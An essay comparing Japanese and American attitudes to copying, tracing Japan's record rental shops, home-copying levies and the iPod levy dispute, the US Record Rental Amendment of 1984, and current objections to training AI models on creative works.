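# Cultural differences in attitudes to intellectual property, from Japanese rental-CD copying to objections to training AI on creative works

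## What copyright covers and how attitudes to copying can be compared

Copyright law gives the makers of books, music, pictures and films some control over who copies their work. Nearly every country has such a law, but countries differ in the copying they allow. People also differ in the copying they think is fair, and their views do not always match the law.

In the mid-1990s, a Japanese teenager could legally rent a CD, copy it at home onto a MiniDisc (a small recordable disc) and return it. In January 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents a range of American creative groups, began a protest against companies that train AI on creative works without a licence. According to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026), the campaign accused them of "illegal mass harvesting". In a statement on the musicians' union page *Stealing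 Isn’t Innovation*, from Local 802 AFM, campaign adviser Moiya McTier said, "Stealing someone's work isn't innovation, it's theft." People call the AI training theft, but not the teenager's copying, even though the teenager got an album for the price of a rental and a blank disc and the artists in the campaign have lost no copy of their work.

The two cases differ in almost everything besides the country, so it would be premature to explain the contrast by national character, with the Japanese relaxed about copying and Americans possessive. In the Japanese case a child copies an album to listen to it, while in the AI case a very rich company copies millions of works to build a product that may compete with them. The cases also come from different decades, and some money did reach the Japanese musicians, by routes that take a few legal terms to describe.

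### Expression, ideas and style

The Japanese Copyright Act defines a work as "a creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments" in literature, scholarship, art or music, in the English translation from Japan's Copyright Research and Information Center (CRIC), *Copyright Law of Japan* (2026). Because copyright covers the expression, a novelist can stop someone from printing her sentences but not from writing another story about a father and son who walk through a ruined country.

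Copyright protects neither facts nor style. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) print a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The imitation is obvious, but the paragraph does not appear in the novel. The usual legal test for infringement is whether the new work is "substantially similar" to the old one, and text of this kind typically is not.

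### Permission and payment

Rights over expression are either exclusive rights, which let the holder forbid a use, or remuneration rights, which only entitle the holder to payment. A studio that wants to film a novel needs the author's permission, and the author may refuse whatever the studio offers. When a Japanese radio station plays a commercial record, however, it owes the record's producer a fee, but the producer cannot stop the broadcast. An exclusive right can also become a remuneration right over time. Japanese performers and record producers can forbid shops to rent out a new record for a period set by the government, between one and twelve months. After that, shops may rent it out but must pay them.

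A copyright exception allows a use without permission, with or without payment. A critic who quotes four lines of a poem in a review relies on one. Japanese law has a long list of exceptions, including ones for libraries, examination papers and Braille. American law relies mainly on a single open-ended defence, fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office stresses that judges must weigh these factors case by case, without a formula.

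Japanese copyright law makes an exception for private copying, which means copying for one's own or one's family's use. The exception does not cover, for instance, music that someone downloads from a source they know to be illegal, or copies made on an automatic duplicating machine that a business sets up for the public. Monolith Law Office, a Japanese law firm, explains that the rule about machines does not apply to document copiers, so a student may copy part of a book for private use on a convenience store photocopier.

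A levy can charge for private copying without anyone monitoring it. From June 1993, Japanese buyers of digital audio recorders and blank discs, including MiniDiscs, paid a levy as part of the shop price. CRIC's *Case Study2 Private Recording & Copyright* gives the rates as 2 per cent of 65 per cent of the catalogue price for a recorder, capped at ¥1,000, and 3 per cent of half the catalogue price for a disc. The levy would be ¥390 on a recorder listed at ¥30,000 and ¥3 on a ¥200 disc. A teenager who copied a rented CD onto a MiniDisc therefore paid the band a small amount, through a collecting society that divides the money among composers, performers and record producers using samples of what stations broadcast and shops rent out.

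Under a compulsory licence, the law allows others to use a work for a fee, and the owner cannot refuse. Japanese school textbooks work in essentially this way. A publisher may print a published poem in a textbook without the poet's permission if it notifies the poet and pays an amount calculated with an official formula. Moral rights, which are an author's personal rights to be named and to object to distortion of the work, are separate from these questions of payment.

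### Where AI training makes copies

A generative AI model is a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer's software runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the expected one, and slightly adjusts the weights to bring it closer. The software repeats this across a vast collection of text or images. The developer needs the works themselves for this, and the U.S. Copyright Office found that copies are made at several stages. Developers download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats, make filtered subsets, and copy the finished dataset onto faster storage. The machines hold batches of works for a short time during training, and the weights may contain copies of some works.

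Only the last of these is seriously disputed as a matter of fact. AI companies told the Office that a model holds statistical relationships and no copy of its training data. Yet models sometimes reproduce a training text word for word, which researchers call memorization. Meta cited a study that put the rate for one model at about one per cent. The Office replied that even one per cent may not be trivial, since that model's dataset held more than 200 million documents. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two courts that reached opposite conclusions. A German court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. American courts have not yet addressed the question. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find a copy inside a model only where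 the work is easy to extract.

There is much less argument about the earlier copies. Most people who wrote to the Copyright Office accepted, or did not contest, that gathering a dataset involves reproduction. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the European Union's highest court, takes the same view of training in his November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). He thinks the court need not decide the point in that case, and his advice does not bind it. The dispute is over whether an exception covers the copying. The artists are therefore right that someone copied their work, although, as their critics say, the artists still have it. This does not settle whether the law should call the copying theft.

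### Law, behaviour and attitude

General claims about how "the Japanese" or "Americans" see copying tend to confuse what the law permits, what people do, and what people think is right. Statutes and judgments establish what the law permits, while sales figures and download counts provide evidence of what people do. To learn what people think is right, researchers have to ask them or design experiments, and such evidence is scarcer.

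What the law allows, what people do and what they approve of can differ widely, as AI imitation of style shows. Copyright law generally allows it and people do it, but many artists hate it. Liang and Lu mention a surge of AI-generated books so large that Amazon limited how many a person could self-publish each week. The artists who sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, complain that its models can reproduce their distinctive styles without authorisation. Someone who inferred these artists' attitudes from their country's law would wrongly conclude that they accept such imitation. Critics of the law add that the value of an artist's work often lies in its style, so artists can lose customers to AI imitations that don't infringe copyright. Defenders answer that a right over style would give individual creators control over broad areas of creative work.

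Inferring attitudes from behaviour is no safer. The teenager's MiniDisc is evidence that home copying was legal and easy, but it does not show whether she thought copying was fair to the band, or whether she thought about the band at all.

Slogans also need careful reading. The Australian journalists' and performers' union MEAA has run a campaign called "Stop AI Theft". Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026) lists what the union asked of a Senate committee in July 2024: payment for work that companies had already used, disclosure of training material, and an opt-out, which allows a use unless the owner objects in advance. These demands look more like a remuneration right with a power to object, which is much weaker than the exclusive right that the word "theft" suggests.

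Opinion also differs within countries. Japanese rights holders argued that free home copying hurt them, and they obtained a levy. Japanese television viewers, however, complained about a control on digital broadcasts, introduced in April 2004, that let them record a programme only once. After heavy criticism, a system that allows ten copies replaced it. Opinion in the West is also divided. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments for its AI study, and commenters disagreed sharply over fair use. The German ruling on ChatGPT and the English ruling on Stable Diffusion differ on what counts as a copy.

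### Five explanations, and what would favour each

With all this taken into account, people in one country may still accept an act that people in another condemn at about the same date. There are at least five possible explanations for such a difference, and more than one may apply.

The most common explanation for differences in attitudes to copying is inherited culture. On this view, schooling, religion or artistic tradition taught people different ideas about what a copy is. The differences should then be older than modern copyright statutes, change slowly, and appear even among people who face the same law and prices. A swing of opinion within a decade would count against this explanation. Statutes are poor evidence for or against it, because governments write them partly to satisfy treaties. CRIC's *Copyright System in Japan* lists many amendments that Japan made to comply with international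 agreements. In 2018, in response to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, Japan extended its standard term of protection from 50 years after the author's death to 70. That extension is weak evidence of a change in Japanese attitudes to copyright.

Income and prices may be a simpler explanation. Students who cannot afford a textbook will copy it, and will probably find ways to justify doing so. If this is the main cause, copying should fall as a country grows richer or as cheap legal alternatives arrive, and poor students in a rich country should behave much like students in a poor one. Lasting differences between equally rich countries with similar prices would be evidence against this explanation.

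Trade could matter more than either. A country that imports most of its films and books saves on royalties paid abroad if its copyright rules are loose, while an exporter gains from strict ones. If trade does matter, policy or public mood should change once a country begins to sell its own works overseas. Japan has at least one rule that fits. Since 2004, its record companies have been able to block imports of discs they released only for foreign markets if those imports would unreasonably cut their profits at home.

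Lobbying is another possible explanation for the differences. Creative industries lobby openly, and an industry body, the Copyright Alliance, catalogues campaigns against "mass theft" in *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*. Technology companies lobby too. When the White House asked for views on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI and Google sent submissions, as did publishers and film studios. If lobbying drives the differences, rules should vary between industries inside a single country, where the culture is the same. Japan created a rental right in 1984 but left books and magazines out of it until 2004, so for twenty years the copyright owners of albums had a right that the copyright owners of comic books lacked, which national culture can hardly explain. Lobbying can also affect attitudes indirectly, through the law. A fifth of the Japanese levy goes to common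 purposes, and the collecting societies have spent that share mainly on teaching the public about copyright.

The remaining explanation is how widespread a practice was when lawmakers acted. A ban on something that millions of households already do is hard to pass and harder to enforce. The Japanese levy is a fairly direct case. CRIC explains that lawmakers spared analogue recorders and tapes partly because so many homes already had them and a new charge would have caused confusion. But lawmakers may also permit a practice because it is rare. When Japan made home copying free in its 1970 Act, hardly anyone had a machine to do it with, apart from large open-reel tape recorders, and lawmakers saw little harm in it. By the time the harm looked serious, people had been free to copy at home for two decades, and lawmakers kept that freedom but added a charge. Good evidence for this explanation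 would be two countries, or two technologies in one country, where lawmakers considered much the same act at different stages of its spread and set different rules. AI training may turn out to be such a case. Japan first allowed copying for computer analysis in 2009, before there were AI image generators for illustrators to object to.

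## Japan's record rental shops and home copying to cassette and MiniDisc

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed its first law on record rental in November 1983, when the trade was three years old and had grown from one shop to well over a thousand. Shimpei Matsuoka recounted the trade's history in *Copyright* (1989), the monthly review of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. He was managing director of JASRAC, the society that licenses music and collects fees for Japanese composers and songwriters. JASRAC had sued the first rental shop, so he was hardly neutral, but he conceded a good deal to the shops.

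### A student business

Three college students opened that first shop in June 1980 in Mitaka, Tokyo. A typical LP cost 2,800 yen, and they rented one out overnight for 200 yen. They thought students wanted to hear new records but couldn't afford to buy many. About 30 shops were open by December, and more than 1,000 by the end of 1981.

The students had a market because records were expensive. Japanese competition law forbids the makers of most goods to set retail prices, but record companies may set them for CDs, as the Recording Industry Association of Japan explains (RIAJ, 2026). Record stores therefore have little room to undercut one another. A rental shop could rent out the same album for less than a tenth of the retail price.

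Japanese shops had rented out books for more than a century without restriction, and this precedent may have made record rental seem less strange. Book rental is the closest thing in this history to an inherited custom. But Matsuoka does not connect the two trades, and he explains the students' idea entirely by prices and pocket money.

A record rented for one night is worth much more to someone who can tape it. The record makers' association, now called RIAJ, reported that 97.4 per cent of people who rented records had taped one, according to *The Act Partially Amending the Copyright Act*, a review of the 1984 legislation by Tayama, Uchida and Suzuki. The association had an interest in a high figure, but this one is not implausible. RIAJ again reported in 2002 that most renters made copies, according to the economist Sumiko Asai's *Relationship between CD Sales and Rentals in the Japanese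 Music Market* (2012). Neither survey shows whether renters felt uneasy about copying.

Students could save a lot of money by renting and taping an LP instead of buying it. A new LP cost 2,800 yen, while Tayama, Uchida and Suzuki give the rental price as 250 yen a day. A student who taped a rented LP also had to buy a blank cassette, but the price of one new LP would cover eleven one-day rentals.

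### The record makers go to court

The record trade was divided over the rental shops. In February 1981 the record makers' association warned that rental would encourage home taping, and asked the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body in charge of copyright, for a right to control the lending of records. But some wholesalers and dealers gladly sold the shops large quantities of records at the normal price. The record makers were furious and cut off sellers they suspected of doing this. One wholesaler sued, and Japan's Fair Trade Commission indicated that it was watching the case.

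In October 1981 all 13 companies in the association asked the Tokyo District Court to stop the shops from lending their records. The Copyright Act gave the companies a right over copying but not over lending, so they argued that the shops rented out records knowing that customers would tape them. The shops answered that they copied nothing themselves and that their customers' taping was lawful private copying. According to Matsuoka, even the companies realised that their legal grounds were weak, but they thought a lawsuit was the best way to publicise the danger. JASRAC, which normally sued only over clear infringement, took the original shop to court in August 1982.

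The record companies did better against shops that let customers copy on the premises. A customer could rent an LP, buy a blank cassette at the counter, copy the LP on a high-speed dubbing machine and return it half an hour later. The Copyright Act allowed people to make private copies by themselves, so the shops tried to stay within it by having customers do the recording. District courts nevertheless quickly ordered shops to stop using the machines.

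The Diet later wrote this distinction into the statute with a 1985 rule against copying on public duplicating machines. A person could therefore lawfully tape an album at home but not on a machine at the shop. Lawmakers treated home copying as small in scale and impossible to police, and the dubbing machine as a business in bulk copying. A customer who uses such a machine can face a civil claim, but only the business that provides it risks criminal penalties.

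### The settlement of 1984

In March 1982 the governing Liberal Democratic Party set up a committee on record rental, which heard from both record makers and rental shops. Members of the Diet introduced the committee's bill that August. They sympathised with manufacturers and record stores over their lost profits, but also listened to young people who liked getting music cheaply. Matsuoka writes that from the first draft the bill was meant to legitimise the rental business while giving rights holders limited control over it.

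The bill took more than 15 months to pass. By then the government was preparing a fuller amendment to the Copyright Act, so the Diet adopted the bill as an interim law. The Diet passed the amendment in May 1984, the interim law came into force in June, and the amendment replaced it on 1 January 1985.

The amendment gave authors (for a record, mainly the composer and lyricist) an exclusive right to lend out copies of their work. Performers and record producers received the weaker right described earlier, which becomes a claim to payment after an initial period that the government set at one year. To prevent evasion, the amendment also treats it as lending when a shop "sells" a record at full price and promises to buy it back within three days for slightly less.

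The one-year period was a compromise. In September 1983 a government advisory committee had recommended giving performers and record producers only a right to payment. The record industry objected strongly and won the power to refuse rentals during the months when they compete most directly with sales.

Lawmakers did not expect the companies to use this power. When the Diet passed the interim law, it also approved a resolution that rights holders should exercise their licensing rights only as part of a fair fee arrangement. Matsuoka says the true purpose was to let shops rent out any record, with or without consent, as long as they paid. By the time of the 1984 amendment, it was "more or less commonly agreed" that performers and producers would never forbid a rental. Their exclusive right therefore worked in practice as a remuneration right with some extra bargaining power.

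The first agreement between the record makers and the shops, which took more than 40 negotiating sessions, followed the same logic. Each company could name up to a fifth of its new recordings as closed to rental, but shops could rent out even these if they paid an extra 100 yen each time. (Matsuoka, normally a dry writer, ends that sentence with an exclamation mark.)

CBS/Sony, whose Japanese parent made the Walkman, soon tested how far the exclusive right could be enforced. It maintained that the agreement had lapsed in April 1986 and asked the Tokyo District Court to ban three shops from renting certain new titles. In November the court accepted that only a very limited number of titles were closed to rental, and refused a complete ban for two-thirds of those. It relied largely on the earlier arrangement, under which everyone had seemed content to settle the matter with a surcharge. Both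 sides appealed, and the case was still pending when Matsuoka wrote.

Record companies later obtained a short head start over the rental shops. The American law professor Salil Mehra, in *The iPod Tax* (2008), dates the first general waiting period to 1991, when shops agreed to hold back new CDs for one week. They extended this to two weeks in 1992 and three in 1994. By the time of Asai's study, most Japanese singles reached the shops within three days and albums within three weeks, while foreign companies insisted on the full year.

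### What the shops paid

JASRAC collected the fees for composers and songwriters, Geidankyo for performers, and the record makers' association for its members. Each charged shops a monthly fee based on how many records they rented out.

Under the late-1980s tariffs that Matsuoka prints, a shop with 5,000 rentals a month owed JASRAC 144,000 yen, and Geidankyo and the record makers 171,000 yen each. The total of 486,000 yen comes to about 97 yen per rental. Shops then charged between 250 and 350 yen for a CD, depending on how long the customer kept it, so roughly a third of the price went to rights holders. Customers who taped rented albums were therefore paying the people who made them, though probably without knowing how much. Shops also paid a surcharge of 560 yen on each CD they bought for rental.

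In fiscal 1987, which ended in March 1988, JASRAC collected about 2.08 billion yen from almost 3,000 shops. Geidankyo received 0.83 billion and the record makers' association 1.48 billion. These amounts add up to 4.4 billion yen, although Matsuoka puts the total at "roughly five billion". The gap may come from the CD surcharges, which record companies collected directly until October 1987, so the association's figure includes only half a year of them.

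The fees were useful income but a small part of the business. They equalled about 1.4 per cent of the value of all the records RIAJ members produced in 1987, which was 311.6 billion yen (RIAJ, 2025).

The composers, performers and record makers divided the money according to what customers rented. Most shops kept their rental records on small computers, and JASRAC sampled these records to estimate how often customers nationwide rented each title. This linked copying to particular musicians, though more loosely than a sale would have.

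Legal certainty helped the rental shops grow. Their number doubled to more than 4,000 within three years of the record makers signing their agreement in June 1985, and Mehra gives a peak of 6,184 in 1989. The record makers had asked the Diet for the power to control the rental business, but the resulting licensed industry was several times larger than the one they had tried to close.

### The MiniDisc and the levy

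The rental fees covered lending, and home copying remained free. Digital recorders reopened the question of whether it should be. Cassette copies sound worse with each generation, but a digital copy, and every copy made from it, can be as good as the original, so one rented CD could in principle supply copies for a whole school.

Many young Japanese encountered this technology through the MiniDisc, which Sony launched in 1992. Like other home digital audio recorders of the time, MiniDisc machines included the Serial Copy Management System. CRIC explains that this system allowed a first digital copy but blocked digital copies of that copy. A teenager and her friend could each record the same rented CD onto a MiniDisc, but neither could make a digital copy of the other's MiniDisc. Because the system did not limit the number of first copies, it was little obstacle to someone who lived near a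 rental shop.

The government introduced the levy already described to cover the first copies, in a December 1992 amendment. Legally, the person who makes a digital recording owes the money each time. Because nobody could collect it that way, the buyer pays once, as part of the shop price. The manufacturer passes the money to a society called sarah, which distributes it through JASRAC, Geidankyo and RIAJ.

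Buyers who never copied music could claim a refund of the levy, but they had to prove that they hadn't copied any and send in a receipt. One member of a government committee remarked that a person had to spend 80 yen to recover 8 yen. The refund kept the levy consistent with its legal theory, under which only people who copy should pay, but few buyers had any reason to claim it.

The levy peaked at 4 billion yen in 2001, according to Mehra, when CD sales were worth 490 billion yen. Mehra writes that it had roughly halved by 2005, but a footnote gives that year's total as 1.5 billion yen, a fall of more than 60 per cent. Japanese listeners were still copying music, but increasingly to devices that the levy did not cover.

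### Why the levy did not reach the iPod

The levy applied only to machines and media that the government listed by Cabinet Order. The list included MiniDiscs and certain recordable CDs, but not players with a built-in hard disk, such as Apple's iPod. In January 2005 the government asked an advisory committee whether to add them. Fourteen of the committee's 21 members were professors. Its chairman, the copyright scholar Nobuhiro Nakayama, also came to head the Japanese branch of Creative Commons, which promotes more flexible copyright licences.

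The committee found that people bought iPods mainly to hold copies of music, just as they had bought MiniDiscs. This was an argument for extending the charge to iPods, since it seemed unfair to charge for MiniDiscs and not iPods.

Some members replied that a hard disk can hold anything, so the levy would fall on people who stored no copied music. Others pointed out that someone who bought a song from an online store and moved it to a player would pay twice, once to the store and once through the levy. And if copy protection let record companies control copying, consumers would be paying for a freedom to copy they no longer had. The committee reached no consensus, and the proposal failed at the end of 2005.

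Several members also worried that the public did not understand the existing levy. The comic artist Machiko Satonaka said there were "many misunderstandings overall". Yutaka Fujiwara, an official at the economy ministry, claimed that few consumers knew they were paying it, and that the management of only one in ten consumer organisations seemed to know of it. His ministry was not responsible for the levy and may have been glad to criticise it. But if he was even roughly right, most people who copied a CD onto a MiniDisc cannot have justified it by thinking they had paid through the levy, so they either saw nothing to pay for or did not think about it.

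Mehra sees the episode as a warning to American scholars who had proposed similar systems, with a charge on devices or internet access in return for free copying. He fears that organised producer groups could use such a system to quietly extract money from consumers who are too scattered to object. He suggests that buyers of copyrighted works should own the body that collects the charge.

Manufacturers also resisted the levy in court. The leading case concerned television recorders, which had their own levy from 1999. Toshiba sold DVD recorders that could receive only digital broadcasts and handed over no levy on them. The society that collected the video levy sued for about 147 million yen. Under the Copyright Act, manufacturers "must cooperate" in collecting the levy, and the society argued that this obliged Toshiba to add the levy to its prices and hand over the money.

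The society lost twice, for different reasons. The Tokyo District Court thought that the recorders were covered but that the duty to cooperate was too abstract to enforce. The Intellectual Property High Court (2011) held that a manufacturer who broke the duty might have to pay damages, but that Toshiba's machines were not covered. The Cabinet Order described recorders that convert analogue pictures into digital ones, and a machine with only a digital tuner has no analogue broadcast to convert. When the government added DVD recorders to the list in 2000, manufacturers had agreed to a levy on recordings of analogue television.

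The judgment concerned video, but the music levy depended on the same kind of list and the same duty to cooperate. The court reasoned that politics and agreement among the interested parties had settled the levy's scope, so judges should not extend it to new machines. In practice, this gave electronics companies considerable influence over whether the levy would cover their new products. Lobbying and timing also produced a rule that is hard to justify on principle, because a song copied to a MiniDisc carried a charge while the same song copied to an iPod did not.

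### Did renting cost the record companies sales?

Japanese record companies have always said that rental hurt them. In the early 1980s their association reported that sales at record stores near rental shops had dropped by an average of 20 to 30 per cent. Some of this effect was probably real. Matsuoka says rental shops undeniably took some customers from record stores.

The national decline was much smaller. In RIAJ's statistics, the value of records produced fell about 6 per cent, from 292.8 billion yen in 1980 to 274.1 billion in 1984. By 1989, when there were more rental shops than ever, it had risen to 383.3 billion, and by 1998 it was 607.5 billion. Rental plainly did not destroy the market, despite the association's warning that it might. But the CD arrived in the same years, and sales might have grown faster without the shops. Manufacturers may also have recovered some of the sales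 lost at nearby stores by selling to the rental shops. In early 1988 there were over 4,000 rental shops, and nearly all stocked CDs, with an average of 1,701 each, or close to 7 million in total.

Not every rental was a lost sale, because many renters were teenagers who could never have bought as many albums as they rented. Matsuoka accepts this and adds that the shops created some new customers for records. The concession carries some weight because Matsuoka was an officer of a society that had sued the shops.

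Asai tried to measure the relationship between rentals and sales directly. The study compared the two for the 478 singles and 387 albums that appeared on Japan's annual charts of the 100 most rented titles from 2005 to 2009. Because a bestseller attracts renters and a much-rented record might attract buyers, Asai estimated two equations together, one for sales and one for rentals. Both allowed for the artist's earlier sales, whether the artist was a solo man or woman, and whether the record came from a major company. For singles, they also included the song's rank on the download chart.

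Asai found that more rentals went with more sales, the opposite of what would be expected if renting replaced buying. For albums, 1 per cent more rentals went with about 1.15 per cent more sales. The estimate for singles was similar, at 1.10 per cent, but much less certain, and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Asai also estimated the effect of sales on rentals. For singles, 1 per cent more sales went with about 0.25 per cent more rentals, while for albums the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Asai concludes that the results do not support the record companies' claim, and that the companies might do better to treat rental shops as another marketing channel.

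I would not put it so strongly, a sceptical record executive might say, and there are good grounds for that.

A song from a popular television drama will sell well and rent well, so sales and rentals will rise together even if a third of the renters would otherwise have bought a copy. The companies wanted to know how many copies the same song would have sold without rental shops, which is hard to estimate by comparing hits with bigger hits.

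Asai's equations can separate the effect of rentals on sales only if an artist's place on a list of the public's 20 favourite acts raises rentals but has no direct effect on sales once the artist's past sales are taken into account. That is hard to believe, since people buy records by their favourite artists. The sample also contains only rental hits, so it can't show how rentals affect sales of obscure records, and Asai had no usable data on prices.

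Another of the study's results could support the companies. Foreign albums, which shops could not rent out for a year, sold nearly twice as many copies as Japanese albums with similar rentals and otherwise similar characteristics. The delay may have protected their sales, but a foreign album had to be exceptionally popular to reach the rental chart a year late, so this comparison is not fair either. On this evidence, rental and sales could both do well at the same time, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many sales were lost to rental.

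Asai also found that an artist's past success was associated with higher album sales but had no clear effect on album rentals. Asai cites a 2008 RIAJ report in which consumers weighed loyalty to an artist against cost. They bought their favourite artists' albums despite the expense, and rented music they were less sure about. This suggests that many people saw buying as something they did for an artist they loved, and copying a rented CD as an ordinary way to hear other music. It does not show whether they thought the copying was fair, because a fan may buy an album simply to own it.

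### The decline of rental

The rental business outlasted the MiniDisc and for a while held up better than CD sales. Asai reports that between 2000 and 2010 the album market fell from 426.4 billion yen to 184.4 billion, while the rental market shrank only from 62.9 billion to 54.7 billion. Rental collapsed after 2010. The RIAJ figures below are in billions of yen.

| Year | Rental payments to record producers | CD albums produced | Streaming revenue |
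|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2.93 | 142.3 | 7.8 (subscriptions only) |
| 2017 | 1.63 | 129.7 | 26.3 |
| 2020 | 0.72 | 96.3 | 58.9 |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 102.1 | 105.6 |

Rental payments fell by more than 92 per cent in nine years, while the value of CD albums fell by about 28 per cent. If most renters would otherwise have bought CDs, some of them should have gone back to buying them as rental declined. People who wanted to own CDs kept buying them, but renters seem to have moved to streaming, which also offers a lot of music for little money and doesn't require a trip to the shop or a blank disc.

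The levy had almost vanished by then too. In 2023 record producers received about 20 million yen from private recording and educational transmissions combined. The system still exists, and in early 2025 RIAJ (2025) announced official approval for the amount of a levy on private video recording, which sarah now handles. Overall, composers have not suffered from the change. JASRAC's royalties passed 150 billion yen for the first time in fiscal 2025, thanks to streaming and large concerts (Sekiguchi, 2026, *JASRAC's record royalties show Japan's music-copyright growth shifting to streaming*).

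Some people in Japan still rent CDs or listen to files copied from them. In December 2025 RIAJ surveyed 4,500 people aged 12 to 69 for its regular study of how people use music, *2025年度音楽メディアユーザー実態調査 定点調査* (2026). They had spent an average of 233 yen on CD rental in six months, down from 338 yen a year earlier, and 11.6 per cent said they wanted to rent CDs in future. Among those who had listened to music in that time, 18.5 per cent had played files copied from CDs, whether rented, borrowed or their own. The share was 32 per cent among men in their fifties, many of whom were teenagers when the rental shops were spreading, and about 8 per cent among boys aged 12 to 19.

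## Record rental and video game rental: opposite outcomes in Japan and the United States

Americans could also rent records in the early 1980s. *Rental Self-Own* (Smith, 2019), an essay on rental shops in the two countries, quotes Benjamin Chait, who ran a shop in Iowa called That's Rentertainment. He told a local newspaper in 1983 that his customers wanted to try new records "without taking the risk of high prices". The students who opened the first shop in Mitaka had much the same idea. But in October 1984, less than five months after the Diet settled the terms of record rental in Japan, the US Congress removed the legal basis of Chait's business.

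### The first-sale rule and the 1984 amendment

American rental shops relied on the first-sale rule, which allows someone who buys a lawful copy of a work to resell it, lend it or rent it out without asking the copyright owner, but not to make further copies. The Supreme Court established the rule in 1908, in a case about a publisher that had tried to fix the retail price of a novel, and Congress later wrote it into the copyright statute. Adachi and Fedrick, in *A Comparison of Responses to the Record Rental Industry* (1991), quote a 1976 congressional report that expressly names rental as something the owner of a record may do with it.

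Record companies in both countries therefore could not stop a shop from renting out records it had bought, so they asked their legislatures for a new right.

The *Record Rental Amendment of 1984* took commercial record rental out of the first-sale rule in the United States. A shop now needed permission from whoever owned the recording, usually a record company, and from the owners of the songs on it. Like the Japanese law, the amendment also covered shops that "sold" a record and bought it back a few days later. Non-profit libraries could go on lending, and shops could go on renting out records they already owned. Copyright owners could sue a shop that rented records without permission, but the shop had not committed a crime. Japan kept its rental shops even though its statutory penalties were harsher, with unlicensed rental punishable by a fine of up to a million yen or a prison sentence.

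Congress left some room for a licensed record rental trade. American law already had a compulsory licence that let a company record a published song for a set fee. The amendment extended this licence to rental and gave the song's owner the same share of rental income as of sales income. Congress also limited the amendment to five years, though it later kept the restriction in force. Adachi and Fedrick thought the cost of getting permission from so many owners would almost certainly deter any shop. In Japan, by contrast, three organisations collected the fees for nearly everything a shop rented out.

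The restriction, which music companies had lobbied for, covers only music. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that it does not apply to audiobooks, although a customer can copy an audiobook as easily as an album.

### Two hundred shops and two thousand

Adachi and Fedrick, law students in Los Angeles, argue that record rental survived in Japan but not in the United States because the Japanese record companies' new right was weaker than the American one and came when the rental trade was already large. The United States had about 200 rental shops in 1984, by the American industry's estimate. Japan had more than 2,000 by the time its law changed, close to a fifth of all its record outlets, and the public was used to them. Congress could close the small American trade without much protest, but Japanese record companies faced a popular one and decided to take royalties from it.

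The timing explanation does not depend on a difference in attitudes to copying. Record companies in both countries wanted to control rental. The Japanese companies went to court to stop it altogether, and accepted payment after they failed to get a ban.

Japan legislated first, but the United States acted at an earlier stage in the growth of its rental trade. The Diet passed its first rental law in November 1983, almost a year before Congress acted, and the American bill took 15 months to become law after the Senate approved it. By then Japan had far more rental shops than the United States, with about half the population. Adachi and Fedrick do not explain why it had so many more. They suggest that the compact disc made rental practical because it does not wear out as an LP does, but Japan had more than 1,000 shops renting out LPs before the first CDs went on sale.

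Prices are a more likely explanation. Japanese record companies could set retail prices, while American stores were free to discount. DeFrance (1999) reports in *Sound Recordings* that a foreign CD in Japan cost $24 to $30 to buy and about $3 to rent. Savings of that size may help explain why rental spread quickly among students.

Adachi and Fedrick's other reason is that Japanese record companies could refuse rental for a year at most, while American companies could refuse it for as long as the copyright lasted. This difference was also partly a result of timing, because the one-year limit was a compromise with a rental trade that already existed. Foreign records at first had no such protection, and Adachi and Fedrick thought a Japanese shop might survive on those alone. This gap may have helped the shops, but they did not depend on it. Foreign companies gained the same protection as Japanese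 ones in 1992, and according to Smith there were still 1,961 rental shops at the end of 2018.

The history of video rental in the United States supports the timing explanation. Film studios asked for control over rental at about the same time as record companies, and a House subcommittee held hearings on both. The video bill failed, partly because video shops protested in large numbers, so video rental, the larger trade, kept the first-sale protection that record rental lost. By 1988 video rental brought in more than $5 billion a year, more than the American cinema box office.

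DeFrance gives a more cultural explanation, that American copyright rewards the individual creator while Japanese copyright puts the common good first. That contrast is too simple. *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes American copyright as a limited monopoly that exists mainly to benefit the public. Lawyers in either country could cite the public interest for or against rental.

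### American records in Japanese shops

Until 1992 a Japanese shop could buy an American album and rent it out repeatedly without paying the American record company anything more. Neil Turkewitz, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), told Adachi and Fedrick that foreign copyright owners were losing a billion dollars a year in royalties. That figure is hard to believe, because DeFrance puts the income of the entire rental trade, for Japanese and foreign music together, at $600 million in 1992. Losses could exceed the shops' income if many customers would otherwise have bought the CD for ten times the rental price, but many renters were teenagers with little money.

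From 1 January 1992, Japanese law let foreign performers and record companies forbid rental for a year and claim payment after that. Japanese companies had the same right, but by then they let shops rent out their new releases within weeks. American companies insisted on the full year. The shops replied that a CD earned most of its rental income in the first month, and they offered higher royalties in return for a shorter wait. According to Smith, the RIAA refused to discuss royalties for later years until the shops stopped their legal efforts to shorten the ban. Turkewitz, by then a vice-president, said that the shops' "private commercial unhappiness" did not amount to a dispute.

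The American record companies were using the law as written. The Diet had passed it on the understanding that record companies would not use their power to refuse rental, and Japanese companies had largely accepted this. They also had to keep working with the rental shops, and were soon promoting singles in them. American companies had less reason to compromise because they had ended record rental at home.

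Makoto Fujimoto, a Japanese high school student who liked Metallica and Guns N' Roses, openly told the *Washington Post* in 1992 that he and his friends rented albums to tape them, because "you can't buy CDs on a kid's allowance." He is only one teenager, but Chait's customers in Iowa would have recognized his reasoning.

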